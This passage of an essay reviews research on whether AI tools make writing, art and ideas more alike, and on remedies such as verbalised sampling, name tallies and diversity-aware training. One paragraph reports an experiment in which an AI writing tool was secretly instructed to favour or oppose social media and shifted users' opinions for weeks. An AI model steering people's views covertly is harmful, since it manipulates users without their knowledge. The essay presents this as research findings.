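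Suggestions also save time. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indian participants averaged 180 seconds per task with AI and 278 without it, while Americans averaged 161 and 232. The time savings didn't differ significantly between the groups, although Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted and had to modify suggestions in slightly more of their tasks. The researchers didn't test whether readers found the essays clearer, so the results can't show whether any gain in clarity offset the loss of style.

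Despite these gains, writers may conform more than is good for the group. Thejaswi and colleagues show mathematically that style can involve this social dilemma, just as story ideas can. A second-language writer may also have little choice. If most applicants for a job polish their letters, one who doesn't may look careless.

But clarity doesn't always require this loss. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* found that asking a model to preserve cultural expressions reduced their removal by 29%, with no measured loss of meaning. A model can correct a misspelled name in the Indian manager's email without changing "Kindly revert back."

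## Published work, lasting effects and feedback into later models

Experiments can show that a chatbot makes people's work more alike, but not how much it has changed published work. To measure that, researchers compare writing or art from before and after the tools appeared, or compare people who adopted the tools with people who didn't. Few such studies exist so far. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the ones they found as part of their meta-analysis, and the result, PsyPost reports, was a small but significant loss of variety.

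### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

Many American universities ask applicants for a personal statement, which should set each applicant apart. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The data came from four universities, according to an earlier version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*.

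| What the researchers compared | Variety after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Words | Higher |
| Ideas in the sentences of one essay | Lower |
| Ideas in different applicants' essays | Lower |

An applicant might write in three consecutive sentences that a summer job taught them resilience, tenacity and fortitude, using different words to repeat one idea. Olmo's stories changed in much the same way during post-training. Only the last row of the table describes homogenisation, since the others describe variety within a single essay or its vocabulary.

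Raters nevertheless judged the later essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the essays' more varied vocabulary, which outweighed their narrower range of ideas. An admissions officer reading many applications might therefore not notice the repetition.

More polished prose doesn't always earn a better mark, though. The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* covers almost 5,000 student reports from a ten-year period. The writing became more formal and positive after 2022, but grades remained stable.

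A before-and-after comparison can show that writing changed, but not why. Access to ChatGPT wasn't the only difference between the earlier and later applicants. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but said that applicants could still write about how race had affected their lives. This may have changed what people wrote about, and the shifts in the essays were strongest among applicants from minority groups.

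In three controlled experiments by Moon and colleagues, using AI produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas, including among applicants from the main study. This makes AI a likely cause of the wider trend, although the experiments don't show how much of the trend it caused.

The trend also doesn't measure how much AI users' essays changed, because the later essays include both assisted and unaided ones. If 30% of applicants had used AI, both essays would be AI-assisted in only 9% of pairs. Variety could therefore have fallen sharply among AI users but only slightly across all applicants.

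In a later study, *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), the same team examined whether the lost ideas were good enough for universities to miss. They had GPT-5-mini write essays to the same prompts, then measured how far each human essay was from the model's usual clusters of ideas. Essays that were one standard deviation further away scored 0.33 standard deviations higher for creativity. The students who wrote them also had slightly higher SAT scores (by 0.10) and college grades (by 0.05).

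The differences in test scores and grades are tiny, and a program scored the essays' creativity. In another task, listing uses for a brick or a knife, the answers furthest from the model's were not clearly more or less original than the others. But if AI mainly left out bad ideas, the unusual answers should have done worse, and they didn't on any of the study's nine measures.

### Artists who adopted image generators

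The essays came from different people each year, so they can't show what happens when one person starts using AI. For *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) followed individual artists on a large art-sharing website. Their data include more than 4 million works by over 50,000 people, about 5,800 of them known users of image generators. They estimated the effect of adopting AI as

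effect = change among adopters − change among other artists

If a fashion for dragons had swept the whole site, it would have affected both groups and cancelled out.

Adopters posted about seven extra works in the month they started using AI and 15 extra in the next, after which the increase shrank. Viewers also marked their works as favourites more often, on about 3% of views by the sixth month, up from 2% before adoption. The table shows changes in novelty, which Zhou and Lee measured by how much works differed from one another.

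| | Average work | Most novel work |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Less novel | More novel |
| Visual style | Less novel | Less novel |

The increase for the most novel subjects was only marginally significant. The artists also chose whether and when to adopt AI, and a new burst of enthusiasm for art might lead someone to post more, explore more subjects and try new software. Zhou and Lee ran several checks that suggest enthusiasm doesn't explain their results, but a randomized experiment could rule it out more firmly.

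Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, looked more closely at the most novel works. They matched AI users with similar non-users in data on 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023. They mapped each picture by the meaning of its subject, then drew the tightest possible boundary around each group's pictures. A picture at a corner of the boundary counted as novel because nothing else in the group lay further out in that direction.

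The AI users' boundary expanded faster than the non-users', and they contributed more of these novel pictures in total. But the share of their pictures that were novel fell. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that AI helped artists find new ideas beyond letting them make more pictures. A made-up artist shows how both results can be true:

| | Pictures a month | Share that are novel | Novel pictures a month |
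|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
| With AI | 25 | 2% | 0.5 |

The artist now contributes more novel pictures than before, but a visitor who opens a picture at random is half as likely to see a novel one. AI can therefore widen the range of a whole collection while making its typical works more alike.

The type of tool may also matter. The boundary didn't expand after the release of Midjourney, a closed product, in February 2022. It began expanding after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that October, which users could retrain on unusual subjects and share in modified versions. More people then contributed novel pictures. Among AI users, the top tenth of contributors' share of novel pictures fell from nearly 35% before image generators to about 23% by the end of 2023, while it stayed above 30% among non-users. Other image tools were improving at the same time, so the timing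 doesn't prove that openness caused the change.

Scientists also seem to be publishing more papers, and the papers seem to be more similar. 刘 (2026), in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and cognition more alike?"), describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles. After ChatGPT's release, the number of articles per author rose, and the articles became more alike in content and style.

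### AI's favourite words in the news

Most news readers don't choose whether a chatbot helped write what they read. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for signs of AI in news text. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, then compared the model's endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the model's endings and 16 times in the human ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

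Juzek then checked whether the 20 most overused words in each language had become more common in real news by 2023 and 2024. For comparison, Juzek also tracked words that the model and people used equally often.

| | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
| AI-favoured words, average of 34 languages | +15.1% |
| Comparison words, average of 34 languages | −4.5% |
| AI-favoured words in Romanian | +88.9% |
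| AI-favoured words in English | +25.5% |
| AI-favoured words in Persian | −33.2% |

The AI-favoured words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The result depends somewhat on the length of the word list, since the average rise was 9.9% with the top 50 words in each language. Juzek also couldn't check whether the mix of news sites had changed, because the collection contains shuffled sentences with no record of their sources. A few new business sites could make "innovative" more common without any journalist changing how they write.

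For ten of the languages, the data go back to 2012. Some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, and their use grew much faster after 2022. This fits the idea that AI speeds up existing trends, but Juzek treats the evidence as correlational.

Wider use of AI-style words also doesn't necessarily reduce variety. A rare word can add variety to a language's vocabulary as it becomes more common, just as the first few river metaphors added variety to the magazine's contest. Juzek mentions a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

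### After people stop using AI

If the similarity came only from text and ideas that people borrow, it should disappear when they work alone again. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 students, who did creative tasks every day for a week, such as listing unusual uses for an object. Of these students, 31 used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Everyone worked without it on days 1 and 7 and in a follow-up survey about a month later. The table shows the average embedding similarity of their ideas.

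| | ChatGPT group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no AI | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Days 2–6, one group with AI | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Day 7, no AI | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Day 30, no AI | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity had disappeared by day 7, but its ideas were still slightly more alike than the other group's. Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenisation persists after people stop using the tool.

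I am cautious about that conclusion. A fading habit should leave a smaller gap after a month than after a day, but this gap doubled. It could have grown by chance, since the last test used only one object, a sponge. Some students may also have kept using ChatGPT during the month. The p-value for day 30 is 0.001 or less, but, as with Doshi and Hauser's results, it probably overstates the certainty. The paper's text also contradicts one of its tables on whether the two groups' ideas were equally novel that day.

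In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with a much shorter delay. They asked 460 people for creative uses for three objects in turn. Some people saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, some saw seven strategies for thinking of ideas, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute and thought of uses for a new object without AI.

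People who had seen ideas did about as well on the new object as those who had never had help. People who had seen strategies gave less original answers than the unaided group, and each person's own answers were more alike. Kumar and colleagues also report that answers became more similar between people in the strategies group.

One possible reason is that strategies are easier to reuse. An idea for a shoe is little help with a bottle, but advice to combine the object with something else works for both. The finding complicates the case for tools that give advice instead of answers, which Anderson and colleagues' experiment with the cards seemed to support. Oddly, though, answers across the strategies group were measurably more alike only after people stopped using AI. The experiment also can't show whether the effect lasts longer than a few minutes.

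Other evidence is mixed. In a design study by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), short-term AI use didn't broadly change people's creative thinking, and participants who were new to AI improved at divergent thinking relative to experienced users. De Rooij and Biskjaer's preliminary evidence of a lasting effect comes from only a few studies.

Opinions may be slower to recover than ideas. 刘's article describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed an AI writing tool to favour or oppose social media. The tool influenced what people wrote, and a survey weeks later found that AI still affected their views on social media and even on the death penalty. The experiment measured the direction of people's opinions, not their variety, but opinions could move closer together if millions of people use a model with the same slant.

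### Models that learn from other models' output

Models can also affect later models. If someone posts a story about Elias the lighthouse keeper and a developer collects it with other web text to train the next model, that model becomes a little more likely to write about Elias. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) predicts that this loop will grow as people post more AI-generated material.

Readers' taste could also pass the habit on to later models. Juzek suggests that people who keep meeting words that AI overuses will find them easier to read and more acceptable. If some of those readers later rate answers for preference tuning, typicality bias could lead them to reward the same words. This second route is plausible, but testing it would take a long study.

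Hintze and colleagues (2025) built a loop from two models. One model drew a picture from a description, another described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from that description. After many rounds, very different starting descriptions had led to about a dozen kinds of generic scene, including lighthouses, grand interiors and cities at night.

Neither model learned anything during this experiment. The pictures became generic because a short description leaves out most of a picture, and the image generator fills the gaps with typical details. For example, a picture of a one-armed clockmaker arguing with a bishop might be described as "two men in an old room", and the next picture would then be generated without any mention of the bishop.

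People usually choose which pictures to keep and share, so a loop without people probably exaggerates the effect. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, considers cultural stagnation a real risk if AI systems stay as they are, but not inevitable, because artists and subcultures have always found ways to resist sameness.

Training models on the output of earlier models adds another source of loss. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text produced by the one before. The text got worse with each generation. One prompt about medieval architecture eventually produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

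This is called model collapse, which happens over several generations of models, whereas mode collapse can happen within one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes it as the removal of a distribution's tails, meaning its rarest outputs. These disappear first because a limited sample can easily miss them. If an idea occurs in a share p of stories, the chance that a sample of n stories doesn't contain it is

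(1 − p)^n

An idea that occurs in one story in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 stories. A model trained only on a sample without the idea could not learn it, and neither could its successors. An idea that occurs in half of all stories would almost certainly survive.

But developers don't have to throw away human text whenever they train a new model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with keeping it and adding the new model's output. They worked out the results for a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy data. If E is the error of the first generation, then after n generations

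error with replacement = n × E

error with all data kept ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and at most about 1.5 times in the second. In the second case it never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total and its mistakes matter less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained small language and image models.

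The web is closer to the second case, because it still contains human text from before ChatGPT. That makes a collapse into nonsense unlikely. But a model can make few errors and still repeat itself, especially if post-training narrows the range of its output again with each generation of models.

Suppose people compare time to a river in 50% of metaphors, a thief in 30% and a staircase in 20%. Suppose also that post-training squares these shares and rescales them, as in the typicality formula when γ is 2. The first model learns only from people. Each later model learns either from the previous model alone or from an equal mixture of that model's metaphors and human ones. The table shows how often each model would choose the river.

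| Generation | Previous model's text only | Half human text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 87% | 78% |
| 3 | 98% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 92% |

In this example, human text stops the river from taking over completely, but the tenth model is still much more repetitive than the first. The loss of variety would be smaller if AI text made up less of the training data, and larger if the "human" half included text polished with AI, because that text would already have lost some of its writers' personal traits.

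It isn't clear how far this has happened in real models. Moon and colleagues, in their study of blind spots, cite research in which newer models appear to be converging, and warn that training on other models' output could add to this over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that more capable models could tailor their answers better to each situation and so become more varied. OpenAI's goblins did pass from one model to the next, but through the company's own training examples rather than the public web.

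### People who avoid sounding like AI

刘's article reports that a growing number of people avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, because they worry that readers will think a machine wrote their work. It also quotes the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who points out that globalisation has reduced the number of languages while new small-scale cultures have kept appearing.

This reaction seems to work best on habits that people have heard about. A writer who doesn't know that Elias is a common name in AI-generated fiction has no reason to rename a character called Elias. Juzek cites evidence that conspicuous AI words in scientific writing, such as "delve", may become less common after public scrutiny, while other words common in AI output keep spreading.

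Avoiding words associated with AI also makes its influence harder to measure. If "delve" becomes less common, people may be using AI less or just deleting the word from its drafts. Deleting it wouldn't make the ideas more varied, as the admissions essays show. Someone who liked the word long before ChatGPT may now feel they have to give it up, which makes their writing a little less their own.

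## Ways to widen what models offer and what people make

A remedy can widen what a model offers without making what people write much more varied. Suppose a chatbot that used to give every writer a river metaphor now offers them all the same five metaphors, including the river. If writers pick at random, two of them will choose the same metaphor 20% of the time. If 60% pick the river and the rest spread evenly over the other four, two writers will match 40% of the time. The raters who help train models tend to prefer familiar text, and writers choosing from a list may do the same.

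Most tests of remedies measure only the model's output, probably because generating a thousand stories is much cheaper than recruiting a thousand writers. These tests show how much variety a remedy makes available, but not how much of it people use.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The simplest remedies change only the prompt. In verbalised sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of a single joke. The ready-made prompt also includes an instruction to sample the responses at random from everything the model might say. A variant accepts only responses with a probability below 10%, which pushes the model towards rarer ones. The user, or a program, then picks one of the five.

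Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's most typical reply depends on the kind of request. For a single joke, it is the most typical joke, but for several jokes with probabilities, it is a spread of jokes, so even a model that always gives its most typical reply has to include some variety. When asked for one US state at a time, models kept naming states like California and Texas. When asked for several states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. However, the model writes these probabilities as text and doesn't read them from its own calculations.

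On poems, stories and jokes, verbalised sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time, with variety measured as one minus the answers' average embedding similarity. In one example, the model continued a story from the words "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, it wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalised sampling, it wrote about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

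Two people who use the method separately should also benefit. The researchers collected 30 answers to each request in lists of five, so only about 14% of the pairs they compared came from the same list. The gain is therefore unlikely to come only from the model avoiding repetition within a list, which it can do easily.

People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

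| | One answer at a time | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

Zhang and colleagues also report that verbalised sampling keeps 66.8% of a base model's variety, based on one family of models, Tulu 3, writing poems. The base model scored 45.4% for variety. After preference tuning, the model scored 10.8% with direct requests, which is 23.8% of the base model's score, and about 30% with verbalised sampling.

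The model has to write five answers even if the user wants only one, and longer lists lower the quality. An AI judge found that the standard prompt made answers somewhat worse, though less so for larger models. Larger models wrote better answers when the prompt asked them to think first or to produce their lists over several turns. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

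### Rewording the request

A user can also ask for a single answer but word the request differently. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their requests for metaphors, with 12 topics and 15 models. One only added the word "creative", another described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and a third added instructions to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else.

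All five made the answers more varied on most embedding measures, and the poet prompt did best. It raised the effective rank of the pooled answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

The most common idea did become less common, falling from 48% to about 34% of the answers that an AI labeller could assign to an idea. However, the share of answers it couldn't assign rose from 20% to around 40%. Some of those may contain new ideas that were too rare to count, and others may just be vaguer. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so it isn't clear whether readers would prefer the poet's metaphors.

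Less evidence supports changing how the program picks tokens. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are too unlikely relative to the most likely one. It barely reduced the repetition, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's own developers collected human ratings in which it produced no more variety than ordinary sampling. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what prompts can do.

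### Banning clichés

Telling models to avoid clichés didn't work in a study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, in which 20 models wrote 44,782 stories under eight strategies. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made repetition slightly worse, though not significantly. A similar instruction made sentence openings more repetitive. In one set of stories, the share of the most common opening rose from 32.5% to 53.8%.

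Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid worked better, but mostly led to new repeated names. Google's Gemma began calling characters Hemlock, and a version of Gemma that Paech and colleagues had trained to avoid overused phrases began using Fitzwilliam. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters without the list, used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times with it.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own method controls the names across a whole collection of stories:

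1. The model writes a story with placeholders where the names should go.
2. It suggests five sets of names, each with a probability, as in verbalised sampling.
3. A program looks up what share of characters already have each name, both in the model's ordinary stories and in the collection so far, and takes the larger figure.
4. The program picks the most probable set in which every name is below 2%, fills in the placeholders and updates its tally.

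If no set qualifies, it takes the one with the least-used names. A gentler version never rules a set out but makes overused names less likely:

chance of choosing a set ∝ stated probability × e^(−λs)

Here s is the sum of the names' shares and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is 10, a set whose names already belong to 10% of the characters keeps 37% of its original weight.

The table shows the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name, and the share of characters in the English stories whose first name appears in official US records.

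| Strategy | Same name | Real first name |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Five sets of names, no tally | 0.8% | 43% |
| Five sets of names, strict tally | 0.4% | 44% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets of names. The tally then halved the remaining repetition, and it also got rid of a recurring name, which the prompt alone couldn't do. In one run of 209 stories without a tally, a small Qwen model named between 9% and 12% of its characters Elara throughout, but with a tally the name soon disappeared.

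Limiting repetition across many stories requires a memory of what earlier stories used. Calling a heroine Elara is fine in any one story, but a model given only one request has no information about how many other heroines have the name. A fixed ban blocks Elara but not Hemlock, which becomes a cliché only after the ban. A chatbot company could keep a tally across its users' stories, but a single user could count only their own.

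The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally. The strict version repeats names less often than human fiction does, which is also unnatural. In a small test, three readers compared 44 pairs of stories and showed no significant preference for or against it.

Names are also easier to replace than plots, because a program can change a name without touching the rest of the sentence, while a new plot requires rewriting the story. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that stories were more alike when the models weren't given five items to include, regardless of the characters' names.

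### Changing the training

Developers can instead train a model to give more varied answers, so users don't have to do anything. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) changes how developers choose the pairs of answers for preference tuning. From many answers to the same request, they take the most unusual one above a quality threshold as the chosen answer, and the least unusual one below a threshold as the rejected answer.

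Suppose "time is a river" scores 8 for quality, "time is a landlord" scores 7.5, and the threshold is 7. Ordinary tuning would reward the river metaphor, but this method rewards the landlord one because it aims to make all the good answers about equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that ordinary training doesn't do this even for answers of equal quality, so a rare one needs the extra reward.

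How developers measure "unusual" matters because common measures of variety favour short texts, so a model could learn to be different by writing less. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) therefore controls for length when selecting the pairs. Chung and colleagues (2025) instead leave the pairs unchanged and, as Li, Zhu and colleagues describe, add a term to the training objective for how much an answer deviates from others.

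Other methods try to restore some of the base model's behaviour. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a finished model to insert a marker into its text, after which it writes more like a base model for a while. People rated its stories as more creative than the ordinary finished model's in 70.3% of cases, and the stories were at least as varied as those from systems that combine several models. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts earlier, giving the base model extra training on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning, on the reasoning that reinforcement learning can only build on what the base model is able to write.

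The most ambitious method separates what a story is about from how well the model tells it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) use one model to tag another's pretraining text with details such as topic, location and characters. The second model learns to write these tags before each passage. Post-training then teaches it to write a good answer for a given set of tags, but doesn't adjust how it chooses the tags. When asked for a story, the model might first pick Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein, then write a story that includes them.

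The researchers measured variety as the average entropy of eight features of the stories, including the setting and the main character's name. These are the results for their largest model:

| | Variety of stories |
|---|---|
| Base model | 8.56 |
| Ordinary post-training | 6.88 |
| Post-training with tags | 8.30 |
| The same model, without writing tags first | 7.01 |

Ordinary post-training reduced the model's variety by 1.68 points, while the new method reduced it by 0.26, about a sixth as much. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about a point.

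The drawback is that a developer has to tag a huge amount of text and train a new model from scratch. When Springer and colleagues used tags only in post-training, a smaller model scored 7.06, not much better than the 6.64 it scored with ordinary post-training. With tags throughout training, it scored 7.67. Their largest model has only 2.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, so the method still needs testing on a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

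All these methods also require deciding how much variety is enough. One option is to aim to match the variety among people by training on human answers, as Skobelev and colleagues did with surveys and computer programs.

### Is the variety hidden or lost?

Researchers disagree about whether a finished model still has the variety it had earlier in training. If it does, a better prompt may be enough to bring that variety out; otherwise, only developers can fix the problem.

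Zhang and colleagues believe much of the base model's variety is still there, because their prompt recovers about two-thirds of it without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the time metaphors. Models already describe time as a thief or a sculptor in response to the plain request, so a prompt can draw on those metaphors.

Springer and colleagues are more pessimistic, having compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models in several sizes. Asking the post-trained models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply, made their stories more varied, but never as varied as the base models' stories. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models generally wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones.

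These results conflict less than they seem to. Springer and colleagues' comparison didn't include verbalised sampling, and in Zhang and colleagues' test even that method left a third of the variety missing. The findings about model size are also compatible, because if larger models start with more variety and lose more of it in post-training, there is more for a good prompt to recover.

The difference between "hidden" and "lost" may also be a matter of degree. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers and to a landlord in 1%. If post-training cubes these shares, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, the river goes from 50 times as common as the landlord to 125,000 times. The model can still produce the landlord comparison, but a user who asked for one metaphor at a time would almost certainly never see it.

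Researchers could use open models to test more directly whether variety is hidden or lost. They would collect good stories that only the base model writes and measure how likely the finished model is to produce each one. The evidence so far suggests that prompts can recover a lot of variety but not all of it, which is a good reason to try them before waiting for better training.

### Giving different people different ideas

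The remedies described so far act on the model. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman also tested one on writers. They replaced Doshi and Hauser's single fixed prompt with ten characters, whom a model invented with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking. One was Carlos, a comedy-loving technology enthusiast from the Caribbean. GPT-4o then wrote 30 plots as each character, all about adventures on other planets.

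| Two plots from | Average similarity (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser's prompt | 91.0 |
| The same persona | 87.4 |
| Different personas | 82.9 |

The personas may not account for all of the added variety. GPT-4 wrote the plots in the first row by answering the same request 30 separate times. GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots in response to a single request for 31 plots, and asking for a list can add variety by itself. That might explain why even one persona's plots were less alike than those from the original prompt. The difference between the last two rows is better evidence of the personas' effect, because the model and the request were otherwise the same.

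Wan and Kalman then gave the plots to human writers. The finished stories were about as varied as stories people wrote without AI, and there was some evidence that they were more varied when writers received one plot. This is one of the few studies to measure both the model's ideas and what people made from them. A user can do little of this alone, because the benefit depends on other writers getting different personas.

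Personas do not replace a varied group of people, however. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, built a persona for each of 644 real writers from details such as their age, education and first language. Three models then did the writers' task of inventing metaphors for experiences like sitting through a boring class. The best model's metaphors were only about 75% as varied as those people wrote without AI. At the highest temperature, one model's variety rose further, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

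Both findings can be true because Wan and Kalman's plots only had to be more varied than the answers to one repeated prompt, and human writers then added their own ideas.

A group can also get more varied help from several assistants. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people's ideas were about as varied with two assistants as without AI. Essay quality improved by 0.33 points on a five-point scale with one assistant and by 0.23 with two, a difference that was not significant. But people found one assistant more helpful, and one participant said that getting suggestions from both models made them less sure of their direction.

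### Choosing which part people do

A group can also keep its variety by having people do the parts of the work that add variety. In Li, Hu and colleagues' writing chains, stories stayed most varied when people planned them or made the final revisions, but human revision lowered readers' creativity ratings more than human planning did. All-AI stories averaged 5.1 out of 7 and all-human stories 4.4. Stories that people revised averaged 4.5, while those that people planned stayed close to the all-AI level.

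Li, Hu and colleagues worked out which job is best for a person by giving each arrangement a score:

score = u × variety + (1 − u) × creativity

Both measures are in standard deviations, and u is how much someone cares about variety, from 0 to 1. Reviewing the AI's drafts was best when u was below about 0.2, planning was best from there to 0.5, and revising was best above 0.5. Writing the draft from an AI's plan was never best. The exact boundaries are uncertain because the differences in creativity among these four arrangements weren't statistically significant. The case for planning is still fairly strong, since it clearly added variety and didn't measurably lower quality. People also enjoyed it about as much as the other jobs.

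Dong and Yakura's experiment with real writers supports the same conclusion. About half of the 644 writers were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other first languages. One group wrote metaphors without AI. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, each with an explanation, before writing their own. A third group thought of a metaphor first, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain it. The table shows how close each group's metaphors were to the group's average, so a lower number means more variety.

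| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI explains the writer's metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. When AI suggested the metaphors, both groups' metaphors became less varied and the difference between the groups was no longer detectable. Most of the variety remained when AI only helped with the explanation.

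That last result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o never touched the metaphors in that group and so was unlikely to make them much more alike. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, the texts were more alike than those written without AI, and at least as alike as those for which AI had suggested the metaphors. People who want to keep their ideas distinct can therefore use AI after they have come up with them, but the resulting texts will still be similar in style.

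Non-native speakers who used AI could talk to it in English or in their own language, with GPT-4o translating the result. Those who used their own language had the most varied metaphors, perhaps because they drew on comparisons that are common in that language but rare in English. But participants chose which language to use, and the differences were small. Translating at the end is easy enough to be worth testing with random assignment.

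Getting people to work this way is harder. Other participants rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. When AI suggested the metaphors, scores for aptness and explanation rose by 3 or 4 points for both native and non-native speakers, and native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise rose by about 5. When AI only helped to explain, native speakers still gained about 3 points on aptness and explanation, but non-native speakers had no significant gain on either. Non-native speakers, who added most to the group's variety, therefore had the least to gain from the arrangement that preserved it. Rewarding originality, which helped in Jo and Raghavan's experiments, might give them more reason to work this way.

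## What would count as enrichment

Most of these remedies aim to restore the variety people would have produced without AI. A tool that enriches expression has to do better than that, and someone who believes AI enriches expression should be able to name a result that would prove them wrong. The table lists six tests of enrichment and, for each, something that could pass it without making a culture richer.

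| Test | What could pass it |
|---|---|
| The works vary more than matched works made without AI | Random words |
| Their ideas vary, as well as their wording | A hundred different ideas, all bad |
| They still vary when only good works count | A wide choice of well-told clichés |
| Some of them go where earlier work hadn't | One startling story and thousands of copies |
| People keep the wider range without the tool | People who have each learned a different bad habit |
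| More kinds of people can express what they mean | Clear emails from everyone, all in the same voice |

The problem of random words also arises in practice. In Dong and Yakura's simulations, one small model produced more varied metaphors than the rest only at a temperature where much of its text was gibberish. Ideas need a separate test because wording can become more varied while ideas become less varied, as happened in the admissions essays.

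The quality test is harder to apply than it looks, because AI can improve many works while narrowing the whole collection. Suppose two groups of 100 writers produce these results:

| Different ideas among | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 stories | 50 | 30 |
| The good stories | 16 | 22 |
| The excellent stories | 5 | 4 |

The group with AI has 20 fewer ideas, but a reader who skips the weak stories has more to choose from, while an editor who publishes only excellent stories has slightly less. Because the effect depends on how good a story has to be, researchers should report variety at several levels of quality and say who gains at each.

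Dong and Yakura's ratings suggest that the choice of level matters in practice. When GPT-4o suggested metaphors, native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise rose by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top. Non-native speakers' scores rose detectably only in the lowest fifth of the range. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas raise the floor but not the ceiling, which fits the non-native speakers better than the native speakers, whose scores also rose near the top.

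### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. A writer can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, for example by telling a ghost story as a tax return. A writer can also explore what a style allows, for example by finding a new solution to a locked-room murder. The rarest kind transforms the style itself so that it allows things it used to rule out, as the first composers to write without a home key did.

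The average distance between works is best at detecting exploration, because it rises when people use more of the range a style allows. It may miss a good combination. A ghost story told as a tax return could have an embedding between those of ordinary ghost stories and ordinary tax returns, and so add little to the average even if it surprises readers. One transformative work among thousands also hardly changes the average, and variety can fall if everyone then copies it.

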